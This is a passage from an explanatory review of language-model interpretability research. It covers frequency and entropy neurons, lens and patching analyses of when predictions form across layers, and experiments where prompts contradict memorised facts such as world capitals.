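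In GPT-2, entropy neurons may also indirectly affect how closely the output follows token frequencies. The model adds its normalisation bias after the division, so an entropy neuron shrinks the rest of the state but not the bias, which orders tokens roughly by frequency. As the rest shrinks, the output should approach the distribution that the bias produces alone. This could explain why entropy neurons changed GPT-2 small's divergence from the unigram distribution much more than token frequency neurons did. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons also inhibit copying from the prompt.

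### Is it sound to retreat to frequencies?

An overconfident model can lower its average training loss by making less confident predictions. Suppose a model gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.47. If it lowered the probability to 0.90, its loss on correct predictions would rise from 0.01 to 0.11, but its average loss would fall to 0.33. So neuron 417 isn't necessarily defective just because it raises the loss on correct predictions.

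A model that lowers its confidence in its top predictions also has to assign the freed probability to other tokens, and corpus frequencies are the best guide if it has no further information about the next token. On this interpretation, moving the output towards token frequencies is good calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct.

Other kinds of neural network behave similarly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on inputs that differed more and more from their training data. The outputs tended towards the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in training. In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the learned constants dominated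 the output. In a language model, the equivalent would be for the prompt-dependent part of the final state to shrink relative to the constant part. Kang and colleagues did not test next-token prediction, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

A fallback that is optimal on average can still mislead. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a network that reverts to a typical value is in some respects more dangerous than one that produces absurd output, because a plausible value raises less suspicion. The same concern may apply to language models, whose fallback consists of ordinary words.

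Frequencies are also the wrong fallback for some kinds of uncertainty. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the usual distinction between randomness that a model cannot resolve and a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. After "The card she drew from the shuffled deck was the ace of", a good model should give each suit a probability of about a quarter. The entropy is fairly high, but more knowledge wouldn't help the model. Moving this output towards corpus frequencies would favour the suit with the most common name and give some probability to words that don't fit. The correlation in Pythia-410M doesn't distinguish such cases from a lack of knowledge, because entropy is high in both.

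Calibration therefore plausibly explains why training would produce token frequency neurons, but the ablations don't establish that these neurons improve calibration. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by absolute changes in loss, which count helpful and harmful neurons the same. A direct test would measure whether ablating the neurons raises the average loss and the calibration error. The experiments also don't link the neurons to wrong answers. The researchers studied next-token prediction on ordinary text and left question answering and reasoning to future work.

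### Larger and post-trained models

The evidence for token frequency neurons comes from three base models with at most about a billion parameters, the newest from 2023. The evidence for entropy neurons covers a somewhat wider range of models, up to Llama2-7B. In both cases, the search covered only the last layer, where a neuron's effect is easiest to trace, and neurons were ablated one at a time.

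In the closest follow-up, *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) applied the same kind of ablation to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion. They ranked last-layer neurons by how much each one affected the loss on rare tokens. About 1 per cent of the neurons had effects well above the smooth curve that the next most influential neurons followed. No such group appeared for common tokens.

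These neurons tended to be active together. The number of dimensions needed to describe 95 per cent of the variation in their activity was 72 to 81 per cent of the number of neurons, compared with 82 to 90 per cent for random neurons. This is a reason to ablate neurons in groups, because when an experimenter removes only one, others that do similar work can partly replace it. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect runs through a frequency vector, and they too used absolute changes in loss, so their rare-token neurons may promote rare tokens, suppress them or do something unrelated to frequency.

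Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, could alter these mechanisms. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that good calibration can emerge from the next-token loss, but that there is no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning, which optimises a different objective. The argument that falling back on token frequencies is sound also depends on the next-token loss, so it is weaker for post-trained models.

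*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. The two sets of neurons largely overlapped and had very similar output weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. That conclusion goes slightly too far, because neurons with unchanged output weights can still become more or less active after post-training. The paper did not examine token frequency neurons, and no published work seems to have tested them in any post-trained model or in any model with more than about a billion parameters.

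## When context takes over within a forward pass

By the last layer, the model has replaced most of its early predictions with tokens that fit the prompt. The depth at which this happens depends on what the model is about to produce. Gupta and colleagues examined this depth for words in ordinary text, answers to factual questions, and tasks with a fixed set of options.

For words and facts, the measure is the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the model's final output token first. A low number means that the final answer was readable early, but not necessarily settled, because another token can take the top rank between that layer and the output.

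### Function words and content words

The researchers gave each model 100,000 prefixes from ordinary text and sorted the words it predicted by part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached the top early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

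Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that models need fewer layers for easier tokens, but base rates offer a less interesting explanation. Common tokens dominate the lens's early predictions, so an early "the" will sometimes match the final prediction by chance, and the measure counts each match as an early arrival. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lens ranks "the" first at layer 1 for every prompt. Of 100 prompts for which the model finally predicts a determiner, 60 get "the" and 40 get other determiners that first reach rank 1 at layer 11. The average for determiners is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 layers, although the lens used no context in the 60 cases. A fixed guess of "the" can't lower the average for nouns in this way.

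The researchers also recorded the layer at which each token last rose to rank 1 and stayed there, so that brief chance crossings wouldn't count. If "the" leads at layer 1, loses the lead at layer 8 and regains it for good at layer 20, its first crossing is at layer 1 but its last is at layer 20. By this measure, function words still reached rank 1 before content words.

Correct predictions at intermediate depths are fairly often lost by the final output. In the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens gets 46.9 per cent of tokens right at some depth (the sum of the shares it first gets right at each depth), but the model's final accuracy is 39.0 per cent. So for about 8 per cent of tokens, the lens was right at some depth but the model's output was wrong. The delay between the first correct prediction and a stable one also depends on the prompt. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token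 Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) used the logit lens on questions about several documents and found a longer delay when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt.

The last-crossing result answers only part of the objection. If a default stays in place until context displaces it, it is never displaced when the final prediction is "the". Both crossings are then at layer 1, and the invented example gives an average of 5 layers by either measure. The flip rates also indicate that most early predictions of very common tokens are wrong. The early arrival of determiners is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred by layer 5 that a determiner comes next.

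The match rates at layer 10 are more informative. The lens's top prediction at that layer was almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words. A predictor that always answered "the" would never match a content word, so the states at layer 10 must already identify a good number of them. Some content words need only the current token, as "Lincoln" does after "Abraham". Others are settled only near the end of the network. In the *Darkness Visible* model, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh of the 12 layers, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reaches the top only in the twelfth. An average of layer 20 for content words probably mixes very different cases.

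A stable prediction may not result from learned processing. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites earlier work in which the top-ranked tokens settled in order of rank, from the first down, even in untrained networks. That doesn't explain why determiners settle before nouns, but it is a reason not to assume that the model has finished a computation when its prediction settles.

### Answers that span several tokens

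To study factual recall, Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of factual statements, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly and tracked each token of the answer separately. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached rank 1 around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

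Local context could explain much of this order. Once the model has produced "New York", those two words are nearly enough to predict "City", and early layers are good at such predictions. The words just before the first token don't identify it, so the model has to recall the fact. The averages also cover different sets of prompts (409 for the first position, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), so part of the difference may come from the mix of facts.

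One-token answers appeared at an earlier layer than the first tokens of longer answers: layer 15 rather than 25 in Pythia-6.9B, and layer 20 rather than 25 in Llama3-8B. The paper suggests that the first token of a long answer is harder because the model must anticipate the rest. But tokenisers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones, so one-token answers are probably more common names on average. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of planning from the effect of name frequency.

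The wrong answers are some evidence against the planning explanation. Gupta and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5, find cases where a model had stated a false fact and mark where the false answer ended. Later tokens still tended to appear at shallower layers than the first, but long answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers. If a model needs extra layers to plan a long answer, it should need them whether or not the answer is true.

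### Tasks with a fixed set of options

The third study used four tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and SST, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt included four solved examples. The researchers tracked the average rank of each option under the tuned lens. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network and stayed there in the second half while the model selected one.

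During the second stage, the models favored certain answers by default. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers leaned towards "A" on MMLU, and on the sentiment task "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer. GPT2-XL, the smallest model, had extreme default preferences.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar preference for "A" at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and suggested that the token's corpus frequency may explain it. Neither group tested whether frequency causes the preference. It could also arise because "A" is the first option in the list, or because the solved examples favour one label.

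A variant of the task in the same paper gives better evidence of a default that comes from training. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X in both the question and the solved examples. Under the logit lens, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B still gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were no longer options. They then switched abruptly to the right letters, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. The models answered these cases correctly, so context did override the default, but only in late layers.

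Token frequency alone does not explain this default. When the options were labelled 1 to 4, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible, although those letters were just as common in the corpus. The models seem to have learned that A to D usually follow a question with lettered options. This is a frequency prior over labels in a particular format, and it applies only after the model has recognised that format from context.

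### Patching a sentiment task into an exam question

The lens results alone can't show that the two stages exist in the model, so Gupta and colleagues tested for the stages with activation patching.

1. Run the model on a sentiment prompt and save the residual stream at the last token position after some layer ℓ.
2. Run the model on an MMLU question and, after the same layer, overwrite the state at the last position with the saved one. The other positions keep their own states, so the later layers can still read the exam question.
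3. Record whether the model answers with a letter from A to D, with a sentiment label or with something else.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with one of the four letters when the researchers patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer beyond the transition. The other models showed the same pattern.

The late patches show that by then the last position's state determines the kind of answer, and the remaining layers don't change it to fit the question. After the early patches, the later layers can still build the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt, so the early state doesn't determine the answer, regardless of what it would decode to.

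The experiment is less informative about a frequency default. If both prompts end in similar tokens, their early states at that position may be so alike that the patch changes little. The patch would also fail to reveal a preference for common tokens if that preference were the same in both prompts. The experiment does not test the claim that the second half of the network chooses between options, because it records only whether the answer is a letter, not which letter it is.

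Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the choice by taking a question whose correct answer was A, reordering the options so that the correct answer became B, and patching states from the second version into the first. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching changed the answer to B only from layer 24 onward. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, a single attention head in that layer caused this effect. So in this model the choice of letter reaches the last position about three-quarters of the way through the layers, which fits the claim that the choice happens in the second half.

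### Where the lens and patching disagree

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to predict the layer at which the patched answer should switch. They defined the transition as the first layer where the top four tokens for MMLU, or the top two for sentiment, are exactly the valid options. The prediction failed only in Llama3-8B, where the predicted layer was too late.

The appendix shows that the strict definition counted layers with near misses as still collecting options. On one sentiment prompt, Llama3-8B ranked "positive" first from about layer 19, but "neutral", which was not an option, still ranked second at layer 28. On MMLU, the model often had three of the four letters in the top four, sometimes with one in lower case. The lens may have read the states correctly and failed only because of this strict definition. Patching is the better guide here because it measures what the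 model answers.

In Olmo, the logit lens lagged for a different reason. The decisive change happened at layer 24, but the lens showed the largest gains for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a couple of layers to turn information in the residual stream into higher scores for particular tokens. A logit lens can therefore still show a default after the decisive change.

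Decisions can also happen at positions that these experiments didn't examine. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would choose. The classifiers worked well in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer".

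To find out what the classifiers had picked up, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place. At the line break, the classifier could still identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. The letter became decodable only in late layers near the end of the prompt. Consistent with this, patching the part of the state that the classifier reads had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the final opening bracket, just before the answer. Because this intervention changed only a few dimensions, it may have missed other information at the line break that the model uses.

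If their account is right, a mid-layer "A" at the last position doesn't mean that the model is considering option A. The model may already have selected the correct text elsewhere but not yet retrieved its letter. The "A" would then be a default placeholder with no influence on the choice.

### Phases of depth

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divide the network into stages without looking at particular tasks. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. From these and other measurements, they propose four stages. The model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text. From about the halfway point, it turns these features into candidate predictions, and finally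 it sharpens the output distribution.

The first layer was the main exception to this robustness. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token, and Lad and colleagues regard the layer as an extension of the embedding. Deleting it produced predictions with very high entropy rather than a single constant token. The model could be falling back on the unigram distribution, which is itself spread over many tokens, or the output could be noise. Lad and colleagues did not compare the output with token frequencies.

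In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how much the later layers contribute, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The size of each layer's addition to the residual stream, relative to the stream itself, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention, which brings in the context.

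They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer changed what it added:

change in layer ℓ = ‖Δ_ℓ − Δ′_ℓ‖ / ‖Δ_ℓ‖

Here Δ_ℓ is the layer's normal addition and Δ′_ℓ is its addition when an earlier layer is skipped. The researchers took the largest value over all positions and prompts, so that even a rarely used dependence would show up. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Skipping it only at earlier positions had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

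Nearly all layers, including most of those in the second half, mattered for the token that the model was currently predicting. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction and do not compute results that other positions reuse. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems. However, the main pattern also appeared in Qwen 3, and the conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds OLMo 2.

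One of their experiments comes close to measuring when context arrives. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the state of a single prompt token after a given layer with an average state. On an arithmetic problem, replacements up to about the middle of the network changed the answer's probabilities, while later ones hardly did. By then, the information needed from that token had apparently reached the other positions. This timing can't hold for every task, since Olmo's decisive attention head for multiple-choice letters is at layer 24 of 32.

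Logit lens results also suggest a midpoint transition, since the lens's predictions began to approach the final ones at about the same depth. But the logit lens decodes early states poorly, so it may make the transition appear later than it is. Lombardo and colleagues compared it with trained lenses in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 and found three phases, covering about 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers. In the first phase, the trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at 20 per cent of positions, rising to 35 per cent. In the middle phase this rose to about 56 per cent, while the logit lens's top prediction matched at only 3 to 10 per cent. Guessing the same token everywhere could not reach 56 per cent, so context has replaced the default at many positions well before the logit lens shows it. In deeper models, the middle phase grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers,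 while the other two hardly grew.

### Do harder predictions use more layers?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use their depth according to the complexity of the task. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. They computed an average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens, and it did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts chained together in MQuAKE questions.

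Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used two main markers for the transition. The first is where layers switch from erasing what is in the residual stream to reinforcing it, as shown by the sign of the cosine similarity between a layer's addition and the stream. The second is where the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. The table gives both as percentages of total depth for the instruction-tuned models. The tasks, from easiest to hardest, are HellaSwag (everyday sentence completion), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME24 (competition maths).

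| Model | Layers start reinforcing: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 | Lens divergence halves: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61, 75, 71 | 79, 82, 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64, 75, 68 | 93, 93, 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58, 69, 65 | 85, 88, 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69, 73, 69 | 95, 92, 92 |

By the first measure, school maths comes slightly later than sentence completion in all four models, but the much harder competition problems come earlier than school maths. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more tokens, not because they compute more per token, though they describe their lens measures as somewhat unstable.

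The two conclusions can be reconciled because Gupta and colleagues measured when the final token becomes readable, whereas the other two groups measured what the layers do. Even if a model ran the same fixed sequence of operations for every token, "City" after "New York" would be readable at an earlier layer than "New", because the information it depends on is available earlier. An early-readable answer therefore shows that fewer layers would have been enough, but the model may still have used the later ones.

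The limited role of later layers may not hold for all tasks and architectures. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that shallow ones matter most when models are evaluated on the likelihood of a text, but that middle and deep ones are essential for reasoning and generating text. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* reports a different depth profile when models plan and use tools over many turns. *DepthBench* (2026) compares architectures and reports that deep layers grow increasingly alike in most of them, but remain distinct in some that change how layers' outputs are combined, such as hyper-connections.

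Context may also lose influence in the final layers. *Deeper is Not Always Better* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a third step after guessing and refining, in which these layers can push a refined prediction back towards generic tokens or towards tokens that alignment training favours. The shift towards generic tokens would fit the frequency mechanisms at the output stage, which act after context has had most of its effect.

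## When the prompt contradicts a well-known fact

Researchers use experiments on contradicted facts to test whether a fact that appears often in a model's training text is harder for a prompt to override. In these experiments, frequency means how often the names of countries and cities occur in that text, rather than how often individual tokens do.

### The world-capitals test

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland?". "Warsaw" is the memorised answer and "London" is the in-context answer. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts and checked which of the two cities appeared in the reply. The prompt includes no instruction to accept or correct the statement, so neither answer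 is clearly a mistake.

The researchers tested the GPT-2 family and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how many of its documents mention each country and city. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. Memorised answers became more common overall as model size increased, first for frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

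Models also accepted an obscure city such as Palikir in the false statement more readily than a famous one such as Beijing. A preference for common tokens would have the opposite effect. The models probably associate Beijing so strongly with China that they are less likely to accept it as another country's capital. The test therefore seems to measure the strength of stored facts, and it provides little evidence about the token-frequency mechanisms at the output stage.

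### Replication on 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the test in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), using 47,299 prompts on 31 models. These were GPT-2, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with up to 32 billion, and Mistral's Ministral-3 with up to 14 billion. Since most of the training data is not public, they estimated each country's frequency from a general word-frequency list.

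A model counted as supporting the frequency effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and its share of memorised answers had to be at least 0.3, and that share had to be at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions. The table shows how much the models differ.

| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth of countries | Memorised answers, most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
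|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3-14B Instruct | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

Frequency matters even among capitals that the model can recall, so ignorance of rare countries' capitals can explain only part of the effect. When the prompt contained no false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named the right capital at least 85 per cent of the time, so ignorance should affect little more than the rarest tenth or two of countries. Yet in Pythia-12B the share of memorised answers keeps rising well beyond that, from 16 per cent in the third-rarest tenth to 74.5 per cent in the most frequent one.

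The replication also confirmed that larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between parameter count and memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals, and it was positive for all five other kinds of fact tested. Some of those correlations arise partly because small models could not recall the facts at all. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book, even when the prompt contained no false statement. The trend is also uneven, since Pythia-2.8B gave more memorised answers about capitals than either of the two larger Pythia models.

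Post-training had no consistent effect. Compared with the base models, it lowered the share of memorised capitals by 10 points on average in Qwen3 and by 14 points in Ministral's reasoning versions, but raised it by 41 points in Ministral's instruct versions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text without chat formatting, so these shifts may not carry over to normal use of the post-trained models.

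### The Qwen3 exception

The country-frequency effect vanishes in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have stored even rare countries firmly enough that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, the general word-frequency list may poorly match the word frequencies in Qwen's unpublished training text.

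The smaller Qwen3 models are evidence against the second explanation, because the same word list predicts the answers of both 4-billion-parameter versions well, with correlations of 0.68, and their training text was presumably similar. They are also a problem for the first explanation, because they reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens too and still show the effect. For the first explanation to hold, a model would have to be large, as well as trained on a large dataset, to store rare facts firmly.

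A model that stores facts firmly should also resist false statements about almost every country. Ministral-3-14B Instruct roughly does, giving the memorised answer 80 to 99 per cent of the time in every group except the rarest. Qwen3-14B does the reverse and accepts the false statement almost every time. It gives the memorised answer only 0.3 to 2.4 per cent of the time across all ten groups, so frequency has hardly any room to show an effect. Qwen3-14B-Base is a better counterexample, because it gives the memorised answer 21 to 32 per cent of the time in every group, and this share doesn't rise with frequency. Neither explanation accounts for that model convincingly.

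### Wording, filler and repetition

Qwen3-14B has memorised the capitals, but whether it gives them depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", its share of memorised answers rose from about zero to 71 per cent. With "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share reached 95 per cent. Similar changes in wording shifted the share by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, but by more than 65 points in at least one model in each newer family.

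A question right after a statement resembles a reading exercise, whereas "of course" usually introduces common knowledge. The larger models may have learned to tell these kinds of text apart. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they are unsure which features of the wording cause the differences.

Irrelevant text can matter almost as much. Putting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of in-context answers from 29 to 93 per cent. Forgetting the statement doesn't explain the rise, since it should have lowered the share. Recency doesn't explain it either, because the share was only 41 per cent when the same filler came before the statement, leaving the statement next to the question. In other model families the filler often lowered the share, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the smallest Ministral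 base model, although the share rose in a few models.

Support for the false statement had a more consistent effect. Adding a fluent passage that elaborated on the statement raised the share of in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the Pythia models, stating it twice raised that share to between 85 and 97 per cent.

The researchers also negated the statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of the two cities. Pythia-12B gave the in-context city the higher probability in 9 per cent of cases, down from 51 per cent without the "not". Pythia-160M still did so in 97 per cent of cases, and even Pythia-2.8B did so in 64 per cent when the plant-cell text followed the statement. In-context answers therefore sometimes come from copying a city name rather than from following what the prompt states.

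### Attention heads for memory and for context

Only attention can bring "London" from the statement to the position where the model answers, so Yu and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that influence the choice. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much the head directly favours one city over the other:

preference of head h = (w_memorised − w_in-context) · o_h

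Here o_h is the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and each w is a city's row of the unembedding. A head in layer 15 of 24 consistently favoured the memorised city, and one in layer 19 favoured the in-context city. The researchers call them the memory head and the in-context head.

They then multiplied a head's value vectors, which carry the information it moves between positions, by a constant. A factor of 0 removes the head's contribution and a negative factor reverses it. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised in-context answers from 26 to 86 per cent and lowered memorised ones from 43 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50 per cent.

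Reversing the memory head also removed the effect of country frequency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 4 per cent of answers were still memorised, so frequency had little to influence. Strengthening the in-context head shifted answers towards the prompt but did not remove the frequency effect.

The name "memory head" may be misleading. Reversing the head raised the number of replies that began by repeating "The capital of" and the country's name from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92 per cent of those 57,440 went on to give the city stated in the prompt. The reversal mainly made the model repeat the prompt's sentence, which suggests that the head normally suppresses copying. But its weights also promote many geographical names, so it could contribute to recall too.

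Later work supports the copying explanation for similar heads. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that the competition between true and false completions takes place in a few specialised heads, and that those favouring the false completion attend to the stated word to copy it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening the heads favouring the true completion can also inhibit a correct answer stated in the prompt. These heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, rather than falsehoods in particular.

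These heads are also specific to certain subjects and models. The two heads in Pythia-1.4B did not control answers on CounterFact, a dataset that includes facts about products and people. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) reproduced the main findings for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that turning the second sentence into a question markedly lowered the logit of the false answer, probably because the model could no longer complete a repeated sentence.

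### Heads that switch roles

A head's role can change depending on how the prompt presents the same falsehood. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage supporting the falsehood. They removed one head at a time from Google's Gemma-2b and measured the change in the probability of the answer given in the prompt. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised this probability most with the single sentence.

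| Head removed | Change with a single false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads worked against the in-context answer in one version and for it in the other. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so a label such as "memory head" is accurate only for a particular kind of prompt.

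Removing more of the helpful heads can undo some of the gain for the same reason. With a coherent passage, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the most helpful head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten.

Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that learns both to recall facts and to copy from its input. A single head in the second layer can do both jobs. When the two conflict, the model gives the memorised answer if

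exp(C_2) × C_4 > exp(C_1) × C_3

C_2 sets how strongly the head attends to the subject, such as "Poland", and C_4 sets how strongly it links that subject to the stored answer. C_1 sets how strongly the head attends to the stated word, and C_3 how strongly it copies that word. If frequent facts get larger values of C_2 and C_4 in training, the prompt will override them less easily. The exponentials, which come from softmax attention, make the outcome sensitive to small changes. Raising C_2 by 0.7 about doubles the left-hand side, which can reverse the answer when the two sides are close. This may partly explain why small changes in wording have such large effects, although real models have many interacting heads.

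Context can override a memorised fact without erasing it. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 78 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't contradict it, and 0.2 per cent of the time after a coherent false passage. The researchers then ran each prompt twice, saving the outputs of a few selected attention heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This raised the share of true answers to 73 per cent, so the model still had access to the facts.

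### Where the two answers separate

To see at what depth the choice becomes visible, Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt. At each layer ℓ they calculated

Δ_ℓ = log P_ℓ(in-context answer) − log P_ℓ(memorised answer)

using the first token of each city. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Dotsinski and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-6.9B, where the layers up to about the 17th of 32 had little effect on either answer's logit.

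Both results rely on the logit lens, which decodes early states poorly, so the choice may begin earlier than it appears to. Removing heads from Gemma-2b suggests that it does. Li and colleagues report that the model has 26 layers, so the influential heads, which are in layers 8 and 9, fall in its first half.

The timing fits the general finding that answers form in the later layers, but it doesn't link the outcome to the common tokens that dominate early predictions. The lens measurement compares only the two cities with each other. No one seems to have tested whether weakening an early preference for words like "the" would change which city the model outputs.

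### Entropy neurons and copying

Entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence through the final normalisation, can also influence copying. *Context Copying Modulation* tested this in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a falsehood, then repeated the sentence without its last word. The researchers fixed the last layer's entropy neurons at their average activation and compared the effect with that of fixing 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The table shows the figures for random sets in brackets.

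| Model | Answers that changed type | "Neither" answers that became in-context | Memorised answers that became in-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The ablation made copying more common in all five models, which supports the claim that entropy neurons inhibit it. But the effect was small, with at most 1 per cent of all answers changing type. A small effect is plausible because these neurons hardly affect the ranking of tokens, so they could change the top answer only when two candidates had almost equal scores.

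Entropy neurons seem to weakly suppress copying in general, and they probably don't determine whether a model answers "Warsaw" or "London". The paper makes the stronger claim that they help to settle conflicts between memory and context. In four of the models, however, most of the shift towards the prompt came from replies that had given neither answer before ablation. Mistral-7B was the only model in which ablating entropy neurons switched a clearly larger share of memorised answers to the prompt's version than ablating random neurons did.

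### What predicts that the context wins

The best predictor of whether a model follows the prompt or the known fact is whether the prompt indicates which source to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with one false sentence per question on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. When told to rely only on the document provided, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the first three gave it between 6 and 12 per cent of the time, Llama 51 per cent and DeepSeek 71 per cent.

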